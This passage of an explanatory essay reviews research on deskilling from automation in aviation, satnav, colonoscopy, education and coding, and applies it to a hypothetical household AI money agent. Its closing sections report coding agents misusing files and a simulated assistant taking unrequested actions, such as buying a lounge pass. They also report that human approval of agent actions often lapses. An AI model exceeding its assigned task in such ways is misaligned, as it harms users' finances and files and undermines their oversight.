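An AI money agent similarly lets its users think about something else. It would make obvious mistakes far less often than this software did, so users would have fewer reminders to check its work. Owen might do better if he reviewed a month's proposals in one sitting, with nothing else to do, than if he dealt with each one as it interrupted his day. The gauge experiment makes that plausible, but it didn't test financial decisions.

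### Why the hard cases come to the least practised person

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how lost skill and poor monitoring combine. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and take over when something goes wrong.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including unusual situations.
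2. Operators then have little practice, so their physical skills deteriorate and they find it harder to recall what they know about the process.
3. When they do have to take over, something is probably wrong, and they need more skill than usual.

Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no such preparation.

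Asking people to watch more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily tell whether those decisions are right, and can at best judge whether they seem acceptable.

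That last problem applies to Owen's pension. He can't check a calculation that weighs thousands of funds, but he can ask whether the result suits someone who plans to retire in eight years. Using an agent makes financial judgment more important relative to calculation, but gives him fewer chances to develop that judgment.

The first automated plants relied on former manual operators, and Bainbridge also worried that later operators would not have their skills. Ruth's daughter would be in the same position as those later operators.

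Bainbridge's argument is weaker when a failure leaves people time to think. She accepted that people can take over if the process can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. Households usually have days to respond, long enough to replace an agent that a bank has blocked.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic while its captain rested and two copilots flew. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.

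The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. They never recognised the stall or tried to recover from it, and the aircraft crashed into the ocean.

The official investigation into the crash emphasised training that the copilots had never received. They had not practised flying by hand at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed in those conditions. People often cite the crash as an example of automation eroding skill, but this gap is closer to missing the chance to learn a skill than to losing one. The investigators also pointed to surprise, poor teamwork and confusing information in the cockpit. The flight director display may have led the crew to believe that their actions were right.

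Casner and colleagues created a similar fault for their 16 pilots by blocking the simulator's airspeed system. Fifteen followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which is part of the correct response, but only five increased engine power. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, and the others had between 4 and 13.

### Making pilots practise

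The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, still regards the loss of manual flying skills as a safety problem. Its magazine *Conversation Aviation* (2026) ranks aircraft upset, in which an aircraft enters an unintended state such as too steep a bank, as the highest-risk area for airlines. The magazine lists degraded manual flying skills among the influences, alongside confusion about what the automation is doing, high workload and unexpected weather.

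Pilots must pass regular tests, but regulators leave airlines considerable freedom over how much hand-flying to allow on ordinary flights. In a revised safety bulletin, EASA asks airlines to balance automation against the need to maintain manual skills, but its recommendations are not mandatory. The bulletin refers airlines to more detailed American guidance from 2022. In a survey reported in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, most respondents wanted pilots to practise hand-flying on ordinary flights, but they disagreed about whether any of this practice should be compulsory.

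American rules require some recent practice. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who navigates by sight and carries no passengers can go almost two years without flying, but one who relies on instruments, which is mentally harder, can go only six months. The shorter limit reflects the finding that mental skills fade sooner.

Compulsory training doesn't always preserve the skills people later need. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested pilots who had four simulator events a year, yet a quarter of the long-haul captains went outside the licensing limits. The captains' latest sessions had focused on operational decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. More simulator hours would therefore help only if pilots spent them practising the skills they need.

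Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest having pilots alternate between long-haul and short-haul flying. In an experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between people and software every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people took over again. This is encouraging for shared work, but ten minutes is too short for people to forget much.

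The case for regular practice is strong, but it doesn't establish how much practice is enough. It is based on comparisons between pilots with different routines and on older research about forgetting. None of these studies randomly assigned some airline pilots to extra hand-flying and compared their skills with other pilots' months later.

A household could copy the idea by limiting its agent to advice for one month a year. Ruth would compare broadband prices herself, and Owen would work out his own trades before looking at the agent's proposal. They should vary the exercise, because practising on the same bill every year might not prepare them for an unfamiliar problem.

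### What carries over to household finance

In most respects, pilots have better protection against losing their skills than savers do. Airlines train them, retest them and pay them to watch the computers. A colleague sits beside them, and a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude will usually hear an alert. If some pilots still lose track of the flight, Ruth and Owen seem unlikely to supervise an agent well in their spare time.

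But savers also have less skill to lose. An A320 pilot may make 16 landings a month, while the French savers rebalanced an account on their own about once every four years. Owen would therefore lose little practice by leaving rebalancing to an agent. Paying bills and following a budget are more like flying, because people without an agent do them often.

Time pressure makes pilots' results look worse than the results for household finances probably would. A pilot who needs ten minutes to diagnose a stall has failed, but someone managing a pension can spend a weekend learning how bonds work and still fix it. The delay does little harm as long as they know that something needs fixing.

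A saver who delegates to an agent may not notice its mistakes for years. If the agent misunderstood his attitude to risk and moved his pension to 90% shares, a rising market would make the mistake look like success. He would probably discover it only when prices fell, perhaps just before he retired. Unlike an airline pilot, he would not have been tested several times a year in the meantime.

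## Drivers and satellite navigation

Casner's pilots could still operate the old equipment without their computers, but many made mistakes when they had to work out where they were. Drivers who follow satellite navigation delegate the same kind of thinking. They resemble ordinary savers more than pilots do, because they were not trained as navigators and are not retested every few months.

### A mental map or a list of turns

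People can find their way without a device by building a mental map of where landmarks lie in relation to each other, or by learning a sequence of turns, such as left at the church and right at the petrol station. The sequence takes less thought on a familiar route, but if the road past the church is closed, only the map helps a driver work out another way.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) explains that the two methods rely on different parts of the brain, and that brain damage can impair one and spare the other. The paper compares turn-by-turn guidance to the second method. The device gives the driver a list of turns, so she doesn't need to remember them, or to use a mental map to plan the route or keep track of where she is.

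### What people know after following a route

Toru Ishikawa and colleagues ran an early and much-cited comparison in 2008, with people on foot. *Don’t ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes how 66 people tried to reach six places in a city, by routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two used a mobile phone with GPS, and 23 used a paper map. A researcher walked the other 21 along each route once, and they then repeated it alone. At each destination, participants pointed back towards the start and sketched the route.

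The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than both other groups. According to the abstract, quoted in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience* (Nova, 2008), they also pointed less accurately and drew poorer sketches than the people who had already walked the routes. That comparison doesn't show much about GPS, because the better group was on its second walk. Jarrett writes that the GPS users' sketches were worse than the map users' too, but the abstract doesn't report that difference. The GPS users also had an unfamiliar device with a screen too small to always show both their position and their destination.

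*Smartphones and Cognition* describes an experiment with experienced drivers that is closer to everyday use. In a simulator, half of them studied a map for as long as they liked and then drove to a destination unaided. The other half saw the map for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. Dahmani and Bohbot list this among several studies in which people who followed guidance learned less about the route. The guided drivers had less time with the map and also didn't have to navigate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

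The clearest example of the trade-off is a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who followed route instructions made fewer mistakes on the way than people with a map or a compass, but learned less about the layout of the area.

### The Montreal drivers

Dahmani and Bohbot tested whether years of GPS guidance make people worse at learning any new area, which would be a more serious loss than not knowing the layout of one. They studied 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Participants estimated how many hours they had used GPS in their lives, then explored two virtual mazes without it.

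In the first maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. Participants saw neighbouring paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair hid an object. The researchers then paired each path with its other neighbour. Someone who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would now go the wrong way, while someone who had learned where the object lay relative to the pyramids could still find it. After the second maze, participants drew a map of it from memory.

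Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 participants back about three years later, and 13 came. They hadn't planned this follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or couldn't be reached. The table compares the two sets of results, where "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Measure | Correlation with lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | Correlation between GPS hours since the first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
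|---|---|---|
| Finding objects after the new pairing, first attempt | −0.22 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Finding objects after the new pairing, second attempt | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| Drawing the second maze | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Landmarks used in the second maze | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Landmarks noticed in the second maze | −0.26 | −0.57 (n.s.) |
| Attempts needed to learn the first maze | −0.06 (n.s.) | 0.12 (n.s.) |

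In the larger group, people who had used GPS more drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks, but the links were weak. For example, GPS use statistically accounted for only about 5% of the differences between drivers in map drawing. Heavy users learned the mazes as quickly as anyone else, but they seem to have relied less on the overall layout.

The correlations among the 13 who came back look much stronger but are much less certain. The true figure for the second attempt could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to −0.91. In a group this small, one or two unusual people can create a strong correlation or hide one. The results for the first maze also don't match, since GPS use was linked to the first attempt in the larger group and to the second attempt in the follow-up. The results for map drawing and landmark use are more consistent, but even those correlations show only that heavier users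 fared worse than lighter users, not how much ability anyone lost.

Heavy GPS users, like the robo-adviser clients, may have been different to begin with. Dahmani and Bohbot reasoned that if people used GPS to make up for poor navigation, heavy users should rate their own sense of direction as worse. They found no such link between lifetime hours of GPS use and self-rated sense of direction, and concluded that GPS use probably caused the decline.

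That reasoning depends on people knowing how well they navigate, and in this study they didn't. Self-rated sense of direction was unrelated to performance in the second maze. In the first, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse after the new pairing. Drivers with poor spatial memory could therefore have used GPS more without believing they had a problem. In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating could have been anywhere from −0.92 to 0.98, so the result rules out very little. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from the follow-up, which justifies a larger study but doesn't establish that GPS use causes decline.

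### What the wider evidence supports

Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. People who used GPS more, or who had just used it in an experiment, knew somewhat less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18, with a plausible range of −0.28 to −0.08). They also rated their sense of direction lower (−0.25). GPS use had no clear link with how well people found their way (0.07, with a range of −0.28 to 0.41).

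Most of the evidence that heavier GPS users know less about their surroundings comes from five observational studies of people's existing habits, all of which found this link. Of the six experiments, two found that GPS users learned less, two found no difference and two found that they learned more. The last two results are weak because one experiment let people use GPS during the test and the other found a benefit on only one of several measures. Miola and colleagues judged that 69% of all the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

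Few studies tested how well people find their way after the device is gone, which matters most here. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments measured people while they were using the device. In the ninth, people wore glasses that displayed GPS directions for about three hours a week over three months. Their wayfinding did not measurably change, but the reviewers rated the study's risk of bias as high, and three months may be too short to show an effect.

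Later work also suggests that the way people use GPS matters. In *How is GPS used?* (2024), Topete, He and colleagues had 61 people, mostly students, learn the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus. Those who said they depended more on GPS tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.34). The correlation with using turn-by-turn directions was −0.23, which was not statistically significant, and performance did not correlate with using GPS to preview a route or check the traffic. The differences between these correlations could be due to chance in a group this size, but they make sense, because a traffic report gives drivers information that even a perfect mental map doesn't contain.

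In a larger sample of 249, people reported using every satnav function less in places they knew well, so they kept practising on familiar roads. If Ruth delegated all her finances to an AI agent, it would do the familiar jobs too, and she would not get that practice.

Topete and colleagues point out that both explanations for the link can be true. People who doubt their sense of direction may use GPS more, practise less and then doubt themselves more. Someone who finds pensions confusing could get into the same cycle with an agent.

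Older drivers offer some evidence on whether people keep a navigation skill they learned before they had GPS. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 people aged 65 or over, who had driven for about 49 years on average. Those who used GPS more often rated their own orientation as worse, but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. Perhaps skills from decades of unaided driving last well. However, most GPS users used it rarely or only on some journeys, so they were still getting practice. Dolan (2024), in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, also reports a study that found no link between relying on GPS and wayfinding ability.

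Among weaker navigators in Morrissey and colleagues' study, those who used GPS drove more than those who didn't. GPS may have given them the confidence to travel, but people who drive more also have more reason to use it.

Following directions probably leaves people knowing less about the places they pass through, but the evidence that it damages their general ability to navigate is much weaker.

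### Directions that mention landmarks

If guidance stops people from learning because they no longer look around, directions that point out landmarks might help. *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* tested this in a driving simulator. One group heard standard directions that gave only the turn. Two other groups also heard about a landmark at the junction, with details that either made it stand out or related it to the driver's interests, such as a sports shop for a football fan.

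Everyone then had to drive without directions. Those who had heard about the landmarks made fewer navigation errors, even though nobody had asked them to learn the route. They found the guided drive no more demanding than the others did, and drove just as well. People can learn something from guidance without extra effort, at least over one session.

Landmarks can also help people learn the overall layout of a place. In *Using virtual global landmark to improve incidental spatial learning* (Liu, Singh and Lin, 2022), 55 people explored a virtual environment. A display that kept the outlines of distant landmarks in view helped people draw a better map afterwards.

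Showing people a map may not be enough. Ding, Chan and Saunders (2026), in *Does viewing a top-down map facilitate spatial learning from navigation*, let people look at a plan of a virtual city or village before exploring it. They found no evidence that this improved the overall accuracy of what people learned. The successful designs gave people information about the area while they moved through it.

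People's reasons for using GPS may also matter. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola et al., 2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map task, even though they also reported depending on it more. This could be because they look at the map differently, or because people interested in maps use GPS that way.

### Finances without a map

A driver can get by without a mental map because she already knows where she wants to go and her phone nearly always works. But people need an overall picture of their finances to decide what their goals are. Ruth and Owen can't sensibly choose between a new roof, a bigger pension contribution and paying off a credit card unless they know roughly what they own, owe and pay in fees.

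Suppose they approve the agent's proposal to move their £9,000 into the account with the one-year lock-in, which will earn them an extra £270. They have another £2,000 in their current account and owe £1,500 on a credit card. The agent has completed its task, and they have followed each step correctly without knowing their overall financial position. When the roofer asks for a deposit, they have only £500 to spare.

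The agent might not have known about the roof. Dahmani and Bohbot give a similar example from the Canadian Arctic, where the Inuit traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and stars. GPS gives them the most direct route, which may not be safe. A traveller who knows the land can reject that route, just as a saver who knows her finances can reject the account with the highest interest rate.

An agent could add the financial equivalent of a landmark to its proposals. When it asks whether to move £9,000 to earn £270 more, it could add that the move would leave the couple with £2,000 within reach for the next year, before paying the credit card. This would take a few more seconds to read, but over time it might teach them how their accounts fit together. A separate page listing all their accounts might teach them less, if people learn about their money the way they learned Ding and colleagues'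 virtual cities. Nobody has tested either idea with an AI money agent.

Users of such an agent may need this help more than drivers do. A driver following directions still sees the church and the petrol station, and may remember them without trying. But Owen could reach retirement without ever seeing his pension fees, unless the agent shows them to him or he looks for them.

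## Doctors, students and programmers when the AI is switched off

Most satnav studies of wayfinding tested people while they still had the device. Since 2023, several research groups have let people work with AI and then tested them without it. Some studied doctors who had decades of experience before the AI arrived, and others studied students and programmers who had it while still learning.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

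In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. The doctor still steers the camera, judges each spot and removes any growths.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports how doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, as part of a trial that turned it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4% (145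 of 648). Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as those of robo-adviser clients: other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors had spent looking, and busier doctors may have hurried. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start (39.7%) also had the largest fall, as would be expected if its rate that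 autumn had been high by chance.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. Yet according to a pooled analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI normally raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to settle this, because the end of screening would have affected them too.

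Even if the AI did cause the fall, skill decay seems an unlikely mechanism. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to lose skills built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to having help become less motivated and less focused without it. Those losses might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a signal that needs further testing.

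### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

In a more recent trial, the same doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Before the trial, seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp is.

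| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The less experienced doctors appeared to gain four points, but this gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for who did each examination, because some of the doctors with low rates did very few in the last phase. The results for both groups are compatible with a fall of about five points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

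The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off after doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

A household whose bank blocks its agent altogether resembles the Norwegian doctors, while one whose agent covers only some accounts is more like the Polish doctors. Ruth might stop watching her finances in general, including the one account the agent can't see.

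The less experienced doctors did not get worse, but they might have improved if they had never used AI, since an average of about 17 months separated their first phase from their last. The trial had no comparison group of trainees without AI, so it provides little evidence about whether they missed out on learning. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three more years of experience could have affected these results.

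### School mathematics with two chatbots

Students have less skill to lose than doctors but more to learn. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. It ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

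Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17% lower on an exam without AI. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling* that most conversations with GPT Base included at least one request for a solution, and that students didn't realise they had learned less. Because the experiment assigned the chatbots at random, it is good evidence that an assistant's design affects learning. But it can't isolate the effect of the hints, because the teachers' input may also have made GPT Tutor more accurate.

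### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Experienced people can miss out on learning too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote code in Python at least once a week. More than half had been programming for seven years or longer, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group had lower average scores at every level of programming experience and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

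The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Both did the research at Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding assistants, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of participants' screens and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

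| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the participants without AI. This may mean that people can use an assistant without learning less, as long as they try to understand what it gives them. But participants chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable, and might have done well with any tool. Those who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling already. The groups are also tiny, and the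 86% comes from just two people.

### Does it matter how people use AI?

Many experiments have this weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes experiments that control how people use AI from those that control only whether people have it and then observe how they use it. Two experiments that controlled only access reached opposite results. In one by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a supervised test without AI, and those who had previously had an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Most of that gain remained a week later. In trials by Grace Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, having had AI lowered later scores by about 0.42 standard deviations.

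In both experiments, the results varied with how people used the AI. In the first, the gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when it was removed. In the second, the harm was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The type of use probably explains part of the difference between the two results. However, people who tend to ask for explanations may also tend to learn more anyway.

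Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence people's use of AI by varying the points deducted for using it. They gave 124 American graduates logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two groups could ask for help and a third could not, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for solving a puzzle and lost a tenth of a point per request in one group, and nearly a fifth in the other.

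| Group | Average requests for help | Improvement from first to last phase (correct objects per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 1.95 |
| Expensive AI | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI | 6.67 | 1.32 |

Going by these averages, people learn less when help is cheaper, but the differences in improvement could easily be due to chance. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI. Every group improved, so any harm was slower learning rather than a loss of skill.

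Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of the middle phase reasoning on their own before asking for help improved more, even after allowing for their initial ability. The number of requests didn't predict improvement. A plausible explanation is that someone who thinks for two minutes before asking for a hint gets more practice than someone who asks at once, although both make one request. But the researchers didn't assign people to think for longer, and they describe the link as an association. The link was also only just distinguishable from zero.

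The longest record comes from Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete at programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their activity. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users on the rosters of elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for these competitions requires real skill, so they admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. The study had to infer who used AI, and it can't rule out that people turned to AI because their progress had stalled.

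### Telling people how they use the AI

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues tested whether they could change people's use of AI without restricting it. They gave 704 British adults ten practice problems on fractions, then a six-question test without AI. Participants knew the test was coming. All except a comparison group with no AI could consult a chatbot during practice, which offered guidance and gave the full answer only if they explicitly asked.

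After each practice problem, some participants received feedback that described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their own practice and gave them something to notice on the next problem. It might point out that the chatbot had done most of the working, but it didn't tell them how much help to ask for. Others earned points for correct answers, with 10 points if they had worked the answer out themselves or with general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

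| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Access to the chatbot alone did not significantly lower test scores, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss or a gain. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group asked for a full answer, which may explain why the result differs from that for Bastani's students. Maier and colleagues think having to ask put people off, whereas most chatbots give the full answer without being asked.

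The two groups that received feedback asked for answers less often and scored about five or six percentage points higher on the test than the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback was assigned at random, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose different habits. The effect on scores is still uncertain, because it passed a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for an improvement, but would have narrowly failed the usual two-sided test. People who received feedback scored about the same as those who had no AI, so the feedback probably prevented some harm without making AI better than practice without it.

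People with feedback were as likely as those without it to ask for at least one answer, but less likely to keep asking. After asking for an answer, they asked for the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% for people without feedback. The reward made people use the chatbot less, but had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. The reward gave people a reason to avoid all help, including hints they could have learned from, though the general guidance cost them nothing.

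For each additional 10 percentage points of problems on which people asked for the answer, their odds of getting a test question right were 32% lower. This is a correlation, and it could arise because people who are bad at fractions have more reason to ask. Nobody tested participants' skill with fractions before they started. Maier and colleagues adjusted for how confident people felt, but confidence is an imperfect measure of skill.

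An AI money agent could give similar feedback. It might tell Ruth that it had chosen her last four tariffs and that she hadn't compared any herself. She could then decide whether she minded. But she has no test to prepare for, so she may care less than Maier's participants did about learning to manage alone.

### Experts, novices and savers

There is stronger evidence that using AI keeps novices from learning than that it erodes experts' skills. The experiments with students and programmers randomly assigned some of them to use AI, then tested everyone without it, and some found harm after less than an hour of use. For experienced doctors, the evidence of harm is one result that could have several causes. Pilots do seem to fly less precisely by hand without practice, but years of supervising an autopilot is a much longer break than the Polish doctors had.

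Most savers are closer to the novices, at least in investing, because they have never learned to choose a pension fund. Ruth is experienced at paying bills, but if her bank introduced an unfamiliar kind of account, she would be in the same position as the programmers with Trio. She could let the agent handle it and never learn how it works.

Savers may lose less learning by delegating than the experiments suggest, because the people without AI in those experiments had to do the work themselves. Students without a chatbot still practised their mathematics, whereas Owen put off his rebalancing and learned nothing from it. People are likely to lose more learning when they delegate a job they can't put off, such as making a first salary last the month, as Ruth's daughter has to.

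## Approving an agent's actions before it acts

Confirm-before-act relies on people to refuse proposals that look wrong, which they may be able to do even if they never learned to choose a pension fund. Their approval is a real decision only if they would have refused a worse proposal. The French savers faced about one such decision a year, but an agent managing all of a household's money could ask for approval dozens of times a month.

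### Programmers who approve nearly everything

Many coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, already ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for a whole job.

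Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous actions when asked for approval. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

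The testers had little at stake. They weren't working on their own projects, and nothing dangerous would run, whatever they clicked. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed that the environment was safe. People protecting their own files might read the requests more carefully. The drop to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth request, since those who never read the requests get there sooner.

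Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result too. It published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands and lets the agent work longer without interruption.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests. Nearly half said they read them carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. But 77% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention, as long as they can tell from the request what kind of action they are approving.

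A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request hadn't told the user enough to make an informed choice. People post reports when something goes wrong, so these numbers don't show how often skipped or uninformative requests lead to harm.

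People can approve an agent's actions without looking and still supervise it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking everything to stepping in when something looked odd. A programmer can do this by watching the agent work, but Ruth is unlikely to watch her agent pay the bills.

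Users may reject more plans because they can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little on its own. Plans also come up less often. However, users may reject a plan just to ask for changes, and Anthropic didn't test whether they notice a dangerous plan.

### Supervising an agent for a day

Most people who use an AI money agent will not be programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed results from 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, which included sorting email and getting to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

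One group approved or refused every action. In the second, software let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven extra ones. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

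People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the extra actions, and those who had help from the software blocked 53.9%. The group with standing rules blocked only about 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and they usually agreed when the assistant asked.

| Extra action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people with software's help | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
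|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never", which might raise its approval rates. That explains little of the difference for spending, because only four of the 35 rule-setters had chosen anything other than "ask". Even if all four had refused the insurance, 54% of the 35 would have approved it. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan couldn't test this.

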